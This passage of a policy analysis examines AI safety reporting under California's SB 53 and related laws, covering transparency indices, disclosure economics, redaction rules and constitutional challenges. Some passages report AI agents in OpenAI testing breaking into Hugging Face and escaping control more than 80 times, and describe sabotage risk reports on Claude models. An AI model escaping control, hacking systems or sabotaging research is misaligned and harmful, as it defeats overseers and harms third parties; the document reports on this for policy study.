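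Some developers might face such a list even if Congress does not act. New York's new office could try to define a "summary" of results by regulation once the RAISE Act takes effect in January. A developer might challenge the rule as going beyond the statute, but the office could reasonably reply that the act's findings call for "standardized" disclosures, which one-word verdicts would not provide.

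## How complete public reports have been, and why developers leave gaps

Real reports tend to resemble Heron 2's short version more than its long one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that they usually published test results but revealed little about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested, yet no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

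### Scores from before the state laws took effect

The index rates each company out of 100 on how much it discloses about its training data, computing and testing, and about how people use its model. The average was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Part of the fall comes from changes in method. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, added new companies and gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. The index also covers much that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so a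 high score doesn't mean that a company has reported well on weapons or loss of control.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Most of the companies had signed in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only if the company's own public documents, gathered by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

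The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the conference version gives 22.9%, but the company scores fit the lower figure.) All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

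A zero on this rubric means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Public reporting was only one of the eight commitments, and a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security mostly don't develop models, and those that do have a good reason not to publish every detail of their defences. Still, as Wang and colleagues point out, at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

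### Frameworks and grades in 2026

Little systematic evidence exists yet on how well large developers meet SB 53's publication duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there has been limited outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audits exist.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Three of the six graded areas bear most directly on reporting:

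| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The grades reflect both what companies disclose and how they behave, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Z.ai, which has no published framework, received a D- rather than an F largely because of the Chinese regulations it operates under. The table is therefore a rough guide to which companies report more, and it can't show whether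 any of them complies with SB 53.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured one part of the problem more precisely. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and seven of them have revised theirs at least once under a new version label. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the developer's own account of each revision.

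Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In the accounts, developers omitted 30% of these changes. They described another 34% only by the general class of commitment affected, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive, so readers had to find the specific change themselves. By a strict measure, developers therefore left 64% of the changes unidentified.

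One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, concerned a model that could speed up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version of the threshold dropped both the number and the dates. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, which would have misled a reader who relied on the announcement alone.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which gives some support to ARI's complaint that leading developers have backed away from their promises. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Some weakenings may be sensible corrections to rules that didn't work, but readers can't judge that if they don't know about them.

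SB 53 doesn't seem to have helped so far. The unidentified share was 60% in the three revisions finished before the law took effect and 67% in the five finished afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse. SB 53 requires a justification, but a developer can write it in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text would achieve most of this with little effort. Anthropic has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, in which 58 of the 86 material changes went unidentified on the strict measure.

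xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes. If xAI meets SB 53's revenue test, it owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't allege a breach, but California's attorney general could reasonably ask about it.

The 64% figure is less certain than the 30%. Claude models did much of the first coding and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes mostly matched on whether an account mentioned a change, but often differed on whether it described the change fully. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments also lowers the 64% to 49%.

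### Late and missing model reports

In 2025, before any US law required a model report, three large developers released prominent models without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, saying the release was experimental and a model card would follow. A short card appeared about three weeks later, and outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a system card because this was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, told critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company didn't publish a card until August.

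Google's explanation would be harder to defend under SB 53, because it would be a stretch to apply the law's exemption for evaluation to an experimental release that ordinary customers can use. OpenAI's explanation would now depend on how much computing power the company used to train GPT-4.1, which it has not published.

In December 2025 Senators Britt, Schatz, Lankford and Coons wrote to eight companies about gaps in their reporting, including the main developers and two makers of companion chatbots, Luka and Character.AI. The senators cited reports of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves and argued that companies that struggle with familiar risks may do worse with complex ones. According to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies to Improve Transparency* (2025), they asked the companies to commit to timely and consistent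 disclosure around model releases, and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. SB 53 does not require companies to publish anything about those effects.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect and concerned a model that did have a report, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated this coding model as its first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The company's safety framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

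OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

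Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The last point seems right whichever reading of the rule is correct, since an amendment with a short justification would have taken little effort. If a company interprets its rules in the same document that reports on a model, it can choose an interpretation under which the model complies.

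The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute does show one benefit of the law. Outsiders could make the accusation only because they could compare the framework with the system card.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it controlled such tests and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct resembles breaches of SB 53, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety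 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The state disputes this and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

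The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on undeployed experimental models, which need no public report, so OpenAI could have published a complete and honest report on every released model without mentioning any of these events.

The attorney general may still bring a case under SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) notes that the office is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with California law. But the state has not settled what full compliance requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail that frameworks need among the choices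 California still has to make.

### Why silence should not pay

An economic theory predicts much fuller reporting than this, even without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. A seller with a good product wants buyers to know it is good, and once the good sellers have disclosed this, buyers become suspicious of those who haven't.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test. Scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a safer model, and every score is equally likely. Readers know that each developer has a score, which it can withhold but cannot lie about. If nobody publishes, readers assume each model has the average score of 50. Any developer that scored above 50 would then gain by publishing.

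Once those developers have published, readers can work out that the silent ones scored between 0 and 50, so they lower their estimate for a silent developer to 25. Developers who scored between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, and the estimate falls to 12.5, then to about 6. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

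### When silence might mean that there are no results

Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* drops the assumption that every seller has information to disclose. Buyers can't tell sellers who have none from sellers who are hiding something, so the unravelling stops partway.

Take 100 developers and suppose that 40 have no test results. They cannot prove this to readers. The other 60 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each publishes if its score is above some cutoff, *t*. Two groups then stay silent:

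- The 40 developers without results. Their models would have averaged 50 if anyone had tested them.
- The developers with results below the cutoff. There are 60 × *t*/100 of these, or 0.6*t*, and their average score is *t*/2, because their scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*.

Readers can't separate the groups, so they give every silent developer the average of the two together:

estimate for a silent developer = (40 × 50 + 0.6*t* × *t*/2) ÷ (40 + 0.6*t*)

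A developer that scored exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If silence earned it a better estimate than its own score, it would stay silent, and so would some developers just above it, which means that the cutoff would have to be higher. If silence earned it a worse one, the cutoff would have to be lower. The estimate must therefore equal *t*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives 2,000 + 0.3*t*² = 40*t* + 0.6*t*². Moving everything to one side and dividing by 100 leaves:

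0.003*t*² + 0.4*t* − 20 = 0

The positive solution is about 38.7, so developers that score below about 39 stay silent. Of the 100 developers, about 37 publish, 23 hide a bad result and 40 have no results to publish. Readers rate all 63 silent developers at about 39. The 23 hiding bad results average 19, so they gain about 20 points by staying silent. Their silence lowers the ratings of the 40 without results to 11 points below what their models deserve on average.

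Even a little doubt about whether a silent developer has results allows many bad results to be withheld. If *p* is the share of developers without results, developers that score below 100 × √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*) can stay silent. This cutoff is about 24 when 10% of developers lack results, and about 9 when 1% do.

The explanations that companies gave in 2025 could create this kind of doubt, because a release may really be experimental and a model may be too weak to need a system card. There is no evidence that Google or OpenAI used these explanations to hide a bad result. But as long as readers accept such explanations, a company that does have a bad result can use them too. Grok 4 is closer to the 1981 case because readers learned from Hendrycks that xAI had run tests. The 1981 theory implies that they should have assumed the worst until August.

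### A duty to disclose only the tests already run

Legislators could respond by requiring every developer to publish any test results it has. In the example, this would work at first, since the 23 developers with hidden results would have to publish them. Readers would then know that a developer that published nothing had not run the test, and would rate its model at the average of 50.

However, the law also removes the reward for testing. Without it, a developer can test its model and publish the score only if it is above 39. About 39% of the time it publishes nothing, and readers rate the model at 39. The other 61% of the time it publishes a score that averages 69. The expected rating is therefore about 57.5, which is 19 points higher than the 39 the model would get without testing. Under the law, a developer that tests must publish the score, which averages 50, and readers also rate an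 untested model at 50. Testing no longer raises the expected rating, but it still costs money and may delay a release. A developer that suspects its model would score 30 can expect a rating 20 points higher if it doesn't test.

Developers do have other reasons to test. Their engineers need to know what a model can do, the EU's code calls for evaluations, and SB 53 requires large developers to run any test they promise in their frameworks. But developers write their own frameworks, and their lawyers may now advise them to promise fewer tests.

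The report should therefore also state what the developer did not test. The law could set a fixed list of risks, perhaps starting with the five areas that ARI proposed. For each risk, the developer would have to report either the test and its result or that it did not test, and why. Heron's developer might write, "We did not test whether Heron 2 can sabotage safety research, because we had no suitable test." Readers could then ask whether the reason was good and whether other developers had managed to test for the same risk. If readers rated unexplained omissions well below 50, developers would again have a reason to test. The requirement would add a sentence or two per risk to the report.

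### Where the model fits AI badly

In the example, every reader understands the score, but real readers often can't compare one developer's results with another's. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. If readers can't tell whether one company's 60 is better than another's 38, the company with the 60 gains little by publishing and the unravelling never starts. Some readers may judge reports by their length instead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a standard form, warns that developers could use a high score for complete documentation as evidence that the testing itself was good.

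The theory also depends on readers acting on bad news, for example by buying from another developer, and customers may not care enough to do so. Most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer, and a customer choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay more to protect them. In the transparency index, the five companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

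Developers may be more willing to report a dangerous ability than a weak safeguard, because the ability can also appeal to customers. In the model, no developer volunteers a low safety score, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. An AI that can do serious damage to computer systems is probably also very good at programming, which is what customers want.

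Finally, publishing carries risks that the simple model leaves out. A specific statement can help competitors or attackers. It can also create legal risk, since California's fines for breaking a framework run up to $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen note. Even a company with good safety practices therefore has a reason to be vague, so readers can't treat vagueness as a sign of bad news, which makes it easier for companies with something to hide to stay vague too.

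## What developers may keep out of the public version

Some gaps in public reports are justified. The laws and bills let developers remove passages on a few specific grounds, and in most cases the developer alone initially decides whether a ground applies.

### Grounds for withholding

In American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The method Heron's developer used to choose and filter its training data would qualify, because a competitor could copy it. Heron 2's score of 38% on the virology test wouldn't qualify, because although publishing it might lose the company some customers, a competitor couldn't use it to build a better model. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would also have let companies withhold "confidential business information", a looser category that might cover almost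 anything a company would prefer its competitors not to read. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes that category.

Developers may also withhold details that would help someone break into their systems or get past their safeguards. This would cover the exact instructions that Heron 2's biology filter follows, because an attacker who had them could test attacks on a copy of the filter. It would not cover the filter's record of blocking 485 of 500 harmful requests. An attacker could infer from that figure that repeated attempts may succeed, but anyone could learn the same thing by trying the model for an afternoon. SB 53 mentions only the developer's "cybersecurity", whereas the FRONTIER Act adds its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework consists largely of descriptions of such mechanisms, so a developer could interpret the federal wording broadly enough to withhold much of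 the document.

The public-safety ground covers details that would help someone cause harm. If Heron 2 found the mistake that was ruining a novice's attempt to grow a virus, the developer should cut the mistake and its correction. It should still report that the model can find such mistakes, since that wouldn't tell anyone how to grow a virus. Deciding what to cut is harder when just knowing where to look would help an expert, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms when they announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

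National security overlaps with public safety but concerns foreign governments and armed forces more than criminals. Suppose a government laboratory tested Heron 2 on nuclear weapons. The developer could withhold the question-by-question results on national security grounds, because they could show a hostile state which gaps in its knowledge the model might fill. Those grounds usually wouldn't cover the fact that the laboratory ran a test, or that a Chinese model had scored higher. Developers are poorly placed to make these judgments because most of their staff don't know what hostile states already know. They may cut harmless material and publish something that an intelligence officer would have removed.

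SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also let a developer leave out anything another law forbids it to publish, such as classified information or personal data.

### From the full draft to the public version

A developer that wants its cuts to stand up to scrutiny would work in roughly this order:

1. It writes the complete report, with every result and explanation, before anyone decides what to remove.
2. It goes through the draft passage by passage and writes down what harm publication would do and which legal ground covers that harm.
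3. It makes the smallest cut that prevents the harm. If one number gives away a training method, the rest of the paragraph can stay.
4. It puts a note in the gap that describes what is missing and why.
5. It stores the full text for at least five years.
6. Under the FRONTIER Act, it also sends the full text to the Under Secretary of Commerce.

The third step is a legal duty in California. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. Section 4(f) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not require necessity, so a developer would only have to be acting for one of the listed purposes. The same bill's rule for licensed verifiers' reports permits redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary", and the sponsors could copy that phrase into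 section 4(f).

For the fourth step, Heron 2's developer might print this note where a passage had been:

> [About 90 words removed. The passage describes how our biology filter scores requests, and publishing it would help people write requests that the filter misses. It contains no test results.]

The last sentence of the note is the most useful because it rules out what a reader would worry about most, but the laws don't require companies to include it. Anthropic's proposal asked companies to identify and justify each cut "briefly", and a company could argue that "removed for security reasons" meets the similar duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. California reasonably makes an exception for descriptions that would themselves cause the harm the cut is meant to prevent, but outsiders can't tell when a company has abused it.

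No one in California's government automatically receives the unredacted text. The attorney general could demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason for suspicion, and the redacted version may not provide one. The redacted version will probably also satisfy New York's closely related RAISE Act, unless that state's new office requires more by regulation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could compare the public and confidential versions of a report as soon as they arrived. The Under Secretary could also set standards by rule for justifying omissions, so that a one-line excuse would not be enough. The effect would depend on whether the office has staff who can tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing result.

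| Rule | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ground | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Trade secrets | Trade secrets |
| Security ground | Security of the model | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and risk-prevention mechanisms |
| Public safety | Yes, if publication would materially compromise it | Yes | Yes |
| National security | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
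| Cut must be necessary | No | Yes | No |
| Developer must explain each cut | Yes | As far as is safe | Yes |
| Same rule for omissions | Yes | No | No |
| Developer keeps the cut text | No specific rule | Five years | At least five years |
| Government receives the full text | No | No | Yes |

The row on omissions may matter most, because a developer can leave information out of a document instead of redacting it. SB 53 requires summaries, and a summary of a 60-page test report leaves out nearly everything without any redaction. Anthropic's proposal would have made companies identify and justify "redactions or omissions". The two later texts regulate only redactions in published documents, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep sensitive findings out of the draft.

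### The redacted audit report

The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator less access to the results of the annual audit, in which an outside firm checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted versions of everything the developer had published. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and send the Under Secretary "a copy of the redacted report". Another clause gives the Under Secretary access to the report on request, but only in redacted form.

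The company under audit would therefore edit the findings before the regulator read them. Suppose the auditor finds that Heron's developer switched off the biology filter for one large customer for three weeks, contrary to its framework. The developer could cut the details by saying they describe a risk-prevention mechanism. The Under Secretary would see a gap and the company's explanation, and would have to decide whether to pursue the matter without knowing what the auditor had found.

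The bill is not entirely consistent on this point. Section 4(f) applies to any report that a developer publishes under section 4, including the audit report, so read literally it would require the developer to send the unredacted audit report too. The developer could comply with both provisions by sending two versions. But courts often prefer a specific clause to a general one, and a right to see the redacted report on request would be pointless if the office already had the unredacted one. The sponsors should require developers to give the Under Secretary the unredacted audit report.

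The biggest developers would have less freedom to redact. Their licensed verifiers would send assessments to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously, at least every six months, and the Under Secretary's office could demand the supporting material. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought the published version cut too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redaction. The bill provides no such review for frameworks, model reports or annual audits. A company with $1 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would need an audit but be too small to need a verifier, so the regulator might see only the redacted audit.

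### When an outside evaluator reads the whole report

Anthropic has tried to reassure readers in another way, by showing an outsider the full text of a report it published. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage its work or other people's. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR both the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

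METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the cuts Anthropic made to the public version of its report. The cuts were fairly small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR considered the scope of the cuts, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with Anthropic. It found them justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

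METR also got Anthropic to change the report, after recommending that it summarise the missing information on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The final report did not give the figures but disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in computing with METR. According to METR, only these cuts were material to its assessment. It relied on the missing information in agreeing that Anthropic's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, so on that point the public has to trust METR's reading of unpublished evidence.

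The next case came in March 2026, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five passages redacted from the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR pointed out that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and suggested adding "operational security" to the public-safety label. It thought that publishing any of the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

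If a passage in a document required by SB 53 is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret, the developer has no commercial ground for cutting it. Labels need checking because such a passage could be mislabelled as a trade secret.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other information out of the report altogether. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed METR's mind. METR downgraded one significant objection to a minor one after Anthropic told it more about the incentives in the model's training. Anthropic also disclosed that a scan of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that an experiment on whether the model could carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems. The omissions in this case seem to have mattered more than the five redactions, which METR said had little influence on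 its conclusions.

A company can also cut material from an evaluator's report. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts to METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. They included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. His assurance is weaker evidence than an outsider's opinion, since METR was vouching for its own document, but readers could at least learn from his list what kind of material was missing.

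An evaluator with access to the full text can confirm that the labels are accurate and that the version it read has no unmarked cuts, and can say whether the hidden passages would change a competent reader's view. It can't confirm that the full report is true or complete, because it sees only what the developer wrote and whatever else the developer agrees to provide. In these cases the developer also chose the evaluator and could have declined to repeat the review. The evaluator's opinion applies only to the version it read. When METR reviewed part of another Anthropic report in May 2026, it published two reviews because it expected the company to revise the public version, and it promised a third if further changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

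### Compelled speech

A legislature can't solve the problem simply by ordering companies to publish more, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it, and this protection covers companies too. How much a state must prove to justify such an order depends mainly on the kind of statement it requires.

The test that is easiest for a state to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. A state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

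The Supreme Court read that rule narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services and abortion was a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. A developer objecting to a required risk report would compare it to the clinic notice, and the state would respond that it is closer to a safety warning.

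In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a California law closer in form to SB 53. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the attorney general would publish the reports. The court said this forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail.

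On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges treated a company's figures for its own emissions, and for the energy it buys, as commercial speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial state interest, and let California collect the figures. But they found that the state probably could not make companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. Those assessments required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputations, as well as value judgments about how a business should respond.

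An AI developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is the same kind of prediction. The state could reasonably answer that the assessment concerns the developer's own product, whereas the climate law asked about events in the wider world, and that SB 53 asks developers to summarise assessments they have already carried out under frameworks they wrote themselves. Still, under the ruling, a state can more safely require some parts of a model report than others. A test score, the number of questions and the record of a filter are facts about things that have happened, and they are also the details that make a report useful to an expert. A requirement to publish the developer's reasons for releasing the model is more open to legal challenge, because a statement such as "We judge the remaining risk acceptable" is an opinion about the future.

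The judges also suggested that California could pursue its aims in other ways, such as by encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. Applied to AI, that reasoning would oddly let a company defeat a reporting rule by pointing out that the state could impose safety standards instead. The court also rejected one of California's arguments because the state hadn't shown that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled people, so records of late and incomplete reports would help California defend SB 53.

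The decision is preliminary. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the trial court has not yet ruled on the merits and that either side may ask the full appeals court to rehear the case. If a court struck down SB 53's risk summaries, a severability clause would help the rest of the statute survive.

The pending case closest to AI safety reporting is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data covering twelve topics. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals"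 about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he decided only that xAI had not earned emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. California's lawyers described the summaries as factual information about a product. Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the state's power to demand information would end, which is also the hard question for safety reports. A ruling for California would help most with the factual parts of a model report, because a description of a dataset involves less prediction than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

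### Trade secrets as property

xAI has a separate objection under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), the company told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. California replies that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

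The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and objected when the agency proposed to disclose some of the data and use it in judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the agency had taken that property depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

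- Before 1972 the law promised nothing specific about confidentiality, so the company had no firm expectation for the government to upset.
- From 1972 to 1978 it guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data could be a taking.
- After 1978 it told companies that the agency might disclose the data. Monsanto knew the terms and chose to apply anyway, so it could not complain.

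Even for the middle period, the usual remedy was payment and not an order to keep the data secret.

AI developers would say that the last of these rules doesn't fit them. Monsanto got a government licence in return for its data, but a company needs no licence to release a model in California. A federal appeals court in Boston took a similar view in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. It reasoned that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not enough of a benefit to justify giving up the secrets. States would reply that a developer who starts training a model today knows what the law requires.

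SB 53 mostly avoids this dispute because it lets developers redact trade secrets. The exemptions Popular AI lists for AB 2013 cover things like aircraft systems and national defence but not trade secrets, which makes that law easier to challenge. Redaction rules therefore help protect safety laws from legal challenges as well as protecting companies, and a legislature that restricted redaction too much would invite a claim for compensation.

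### Why a confidential filing is easier to defend

A report that only officials read should raise weaker objections about compelled speech and trade secrets. The company doesn't have to give its customers a message or take a public position on a contested subject, and agencies have long collected confidential information in tax returns and drug applications. A trade secret also keeps its commercial value if officials must protect it, as they must when a law exempts the filing from public-records requests.

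Under *Monsanto*, a state that guarantees confidentiality and later publishes the information may have to compensate the developer. Legislators who may want to release some filings should write the conditions for release into the law from the start, so that developers know them before they submit anything.

A disclosure requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the government promises to keep the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The decision rested on freedom of association, which a test score doesn't involve. But the Court also had evidence that the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings on its website, and evidence of similar leaks could help a developer worried about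 its model weights challenge a reporting requirement.

A confidential channel might weaken the case for requiring public reports. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could argue that the state should collect the information privately because that would burden speech less. The state's best answer is that customers need the information to choose a model and researchers need it to check tests, and neither group can see confidential reports. This argument supports publishing scores and safeguards much better than it supports publishing the layout of a data centre.

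Neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has decided whether a report on an AI model's catastrophic risks is commercial speech. The Supreme Court also hasn't said which First Amendment test applies to a safety filing that only officials will read. *X Corp.* leaves that question open because the attorney general in that case was going to publish the reports that companies submitted.

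## Confidential reports to a regulator

California has collected confidential filings about models that companies use internally since January 2026. SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model until the company makes it available to others, so a confidential filing may be the only account of that model that anyone outside the company receives.

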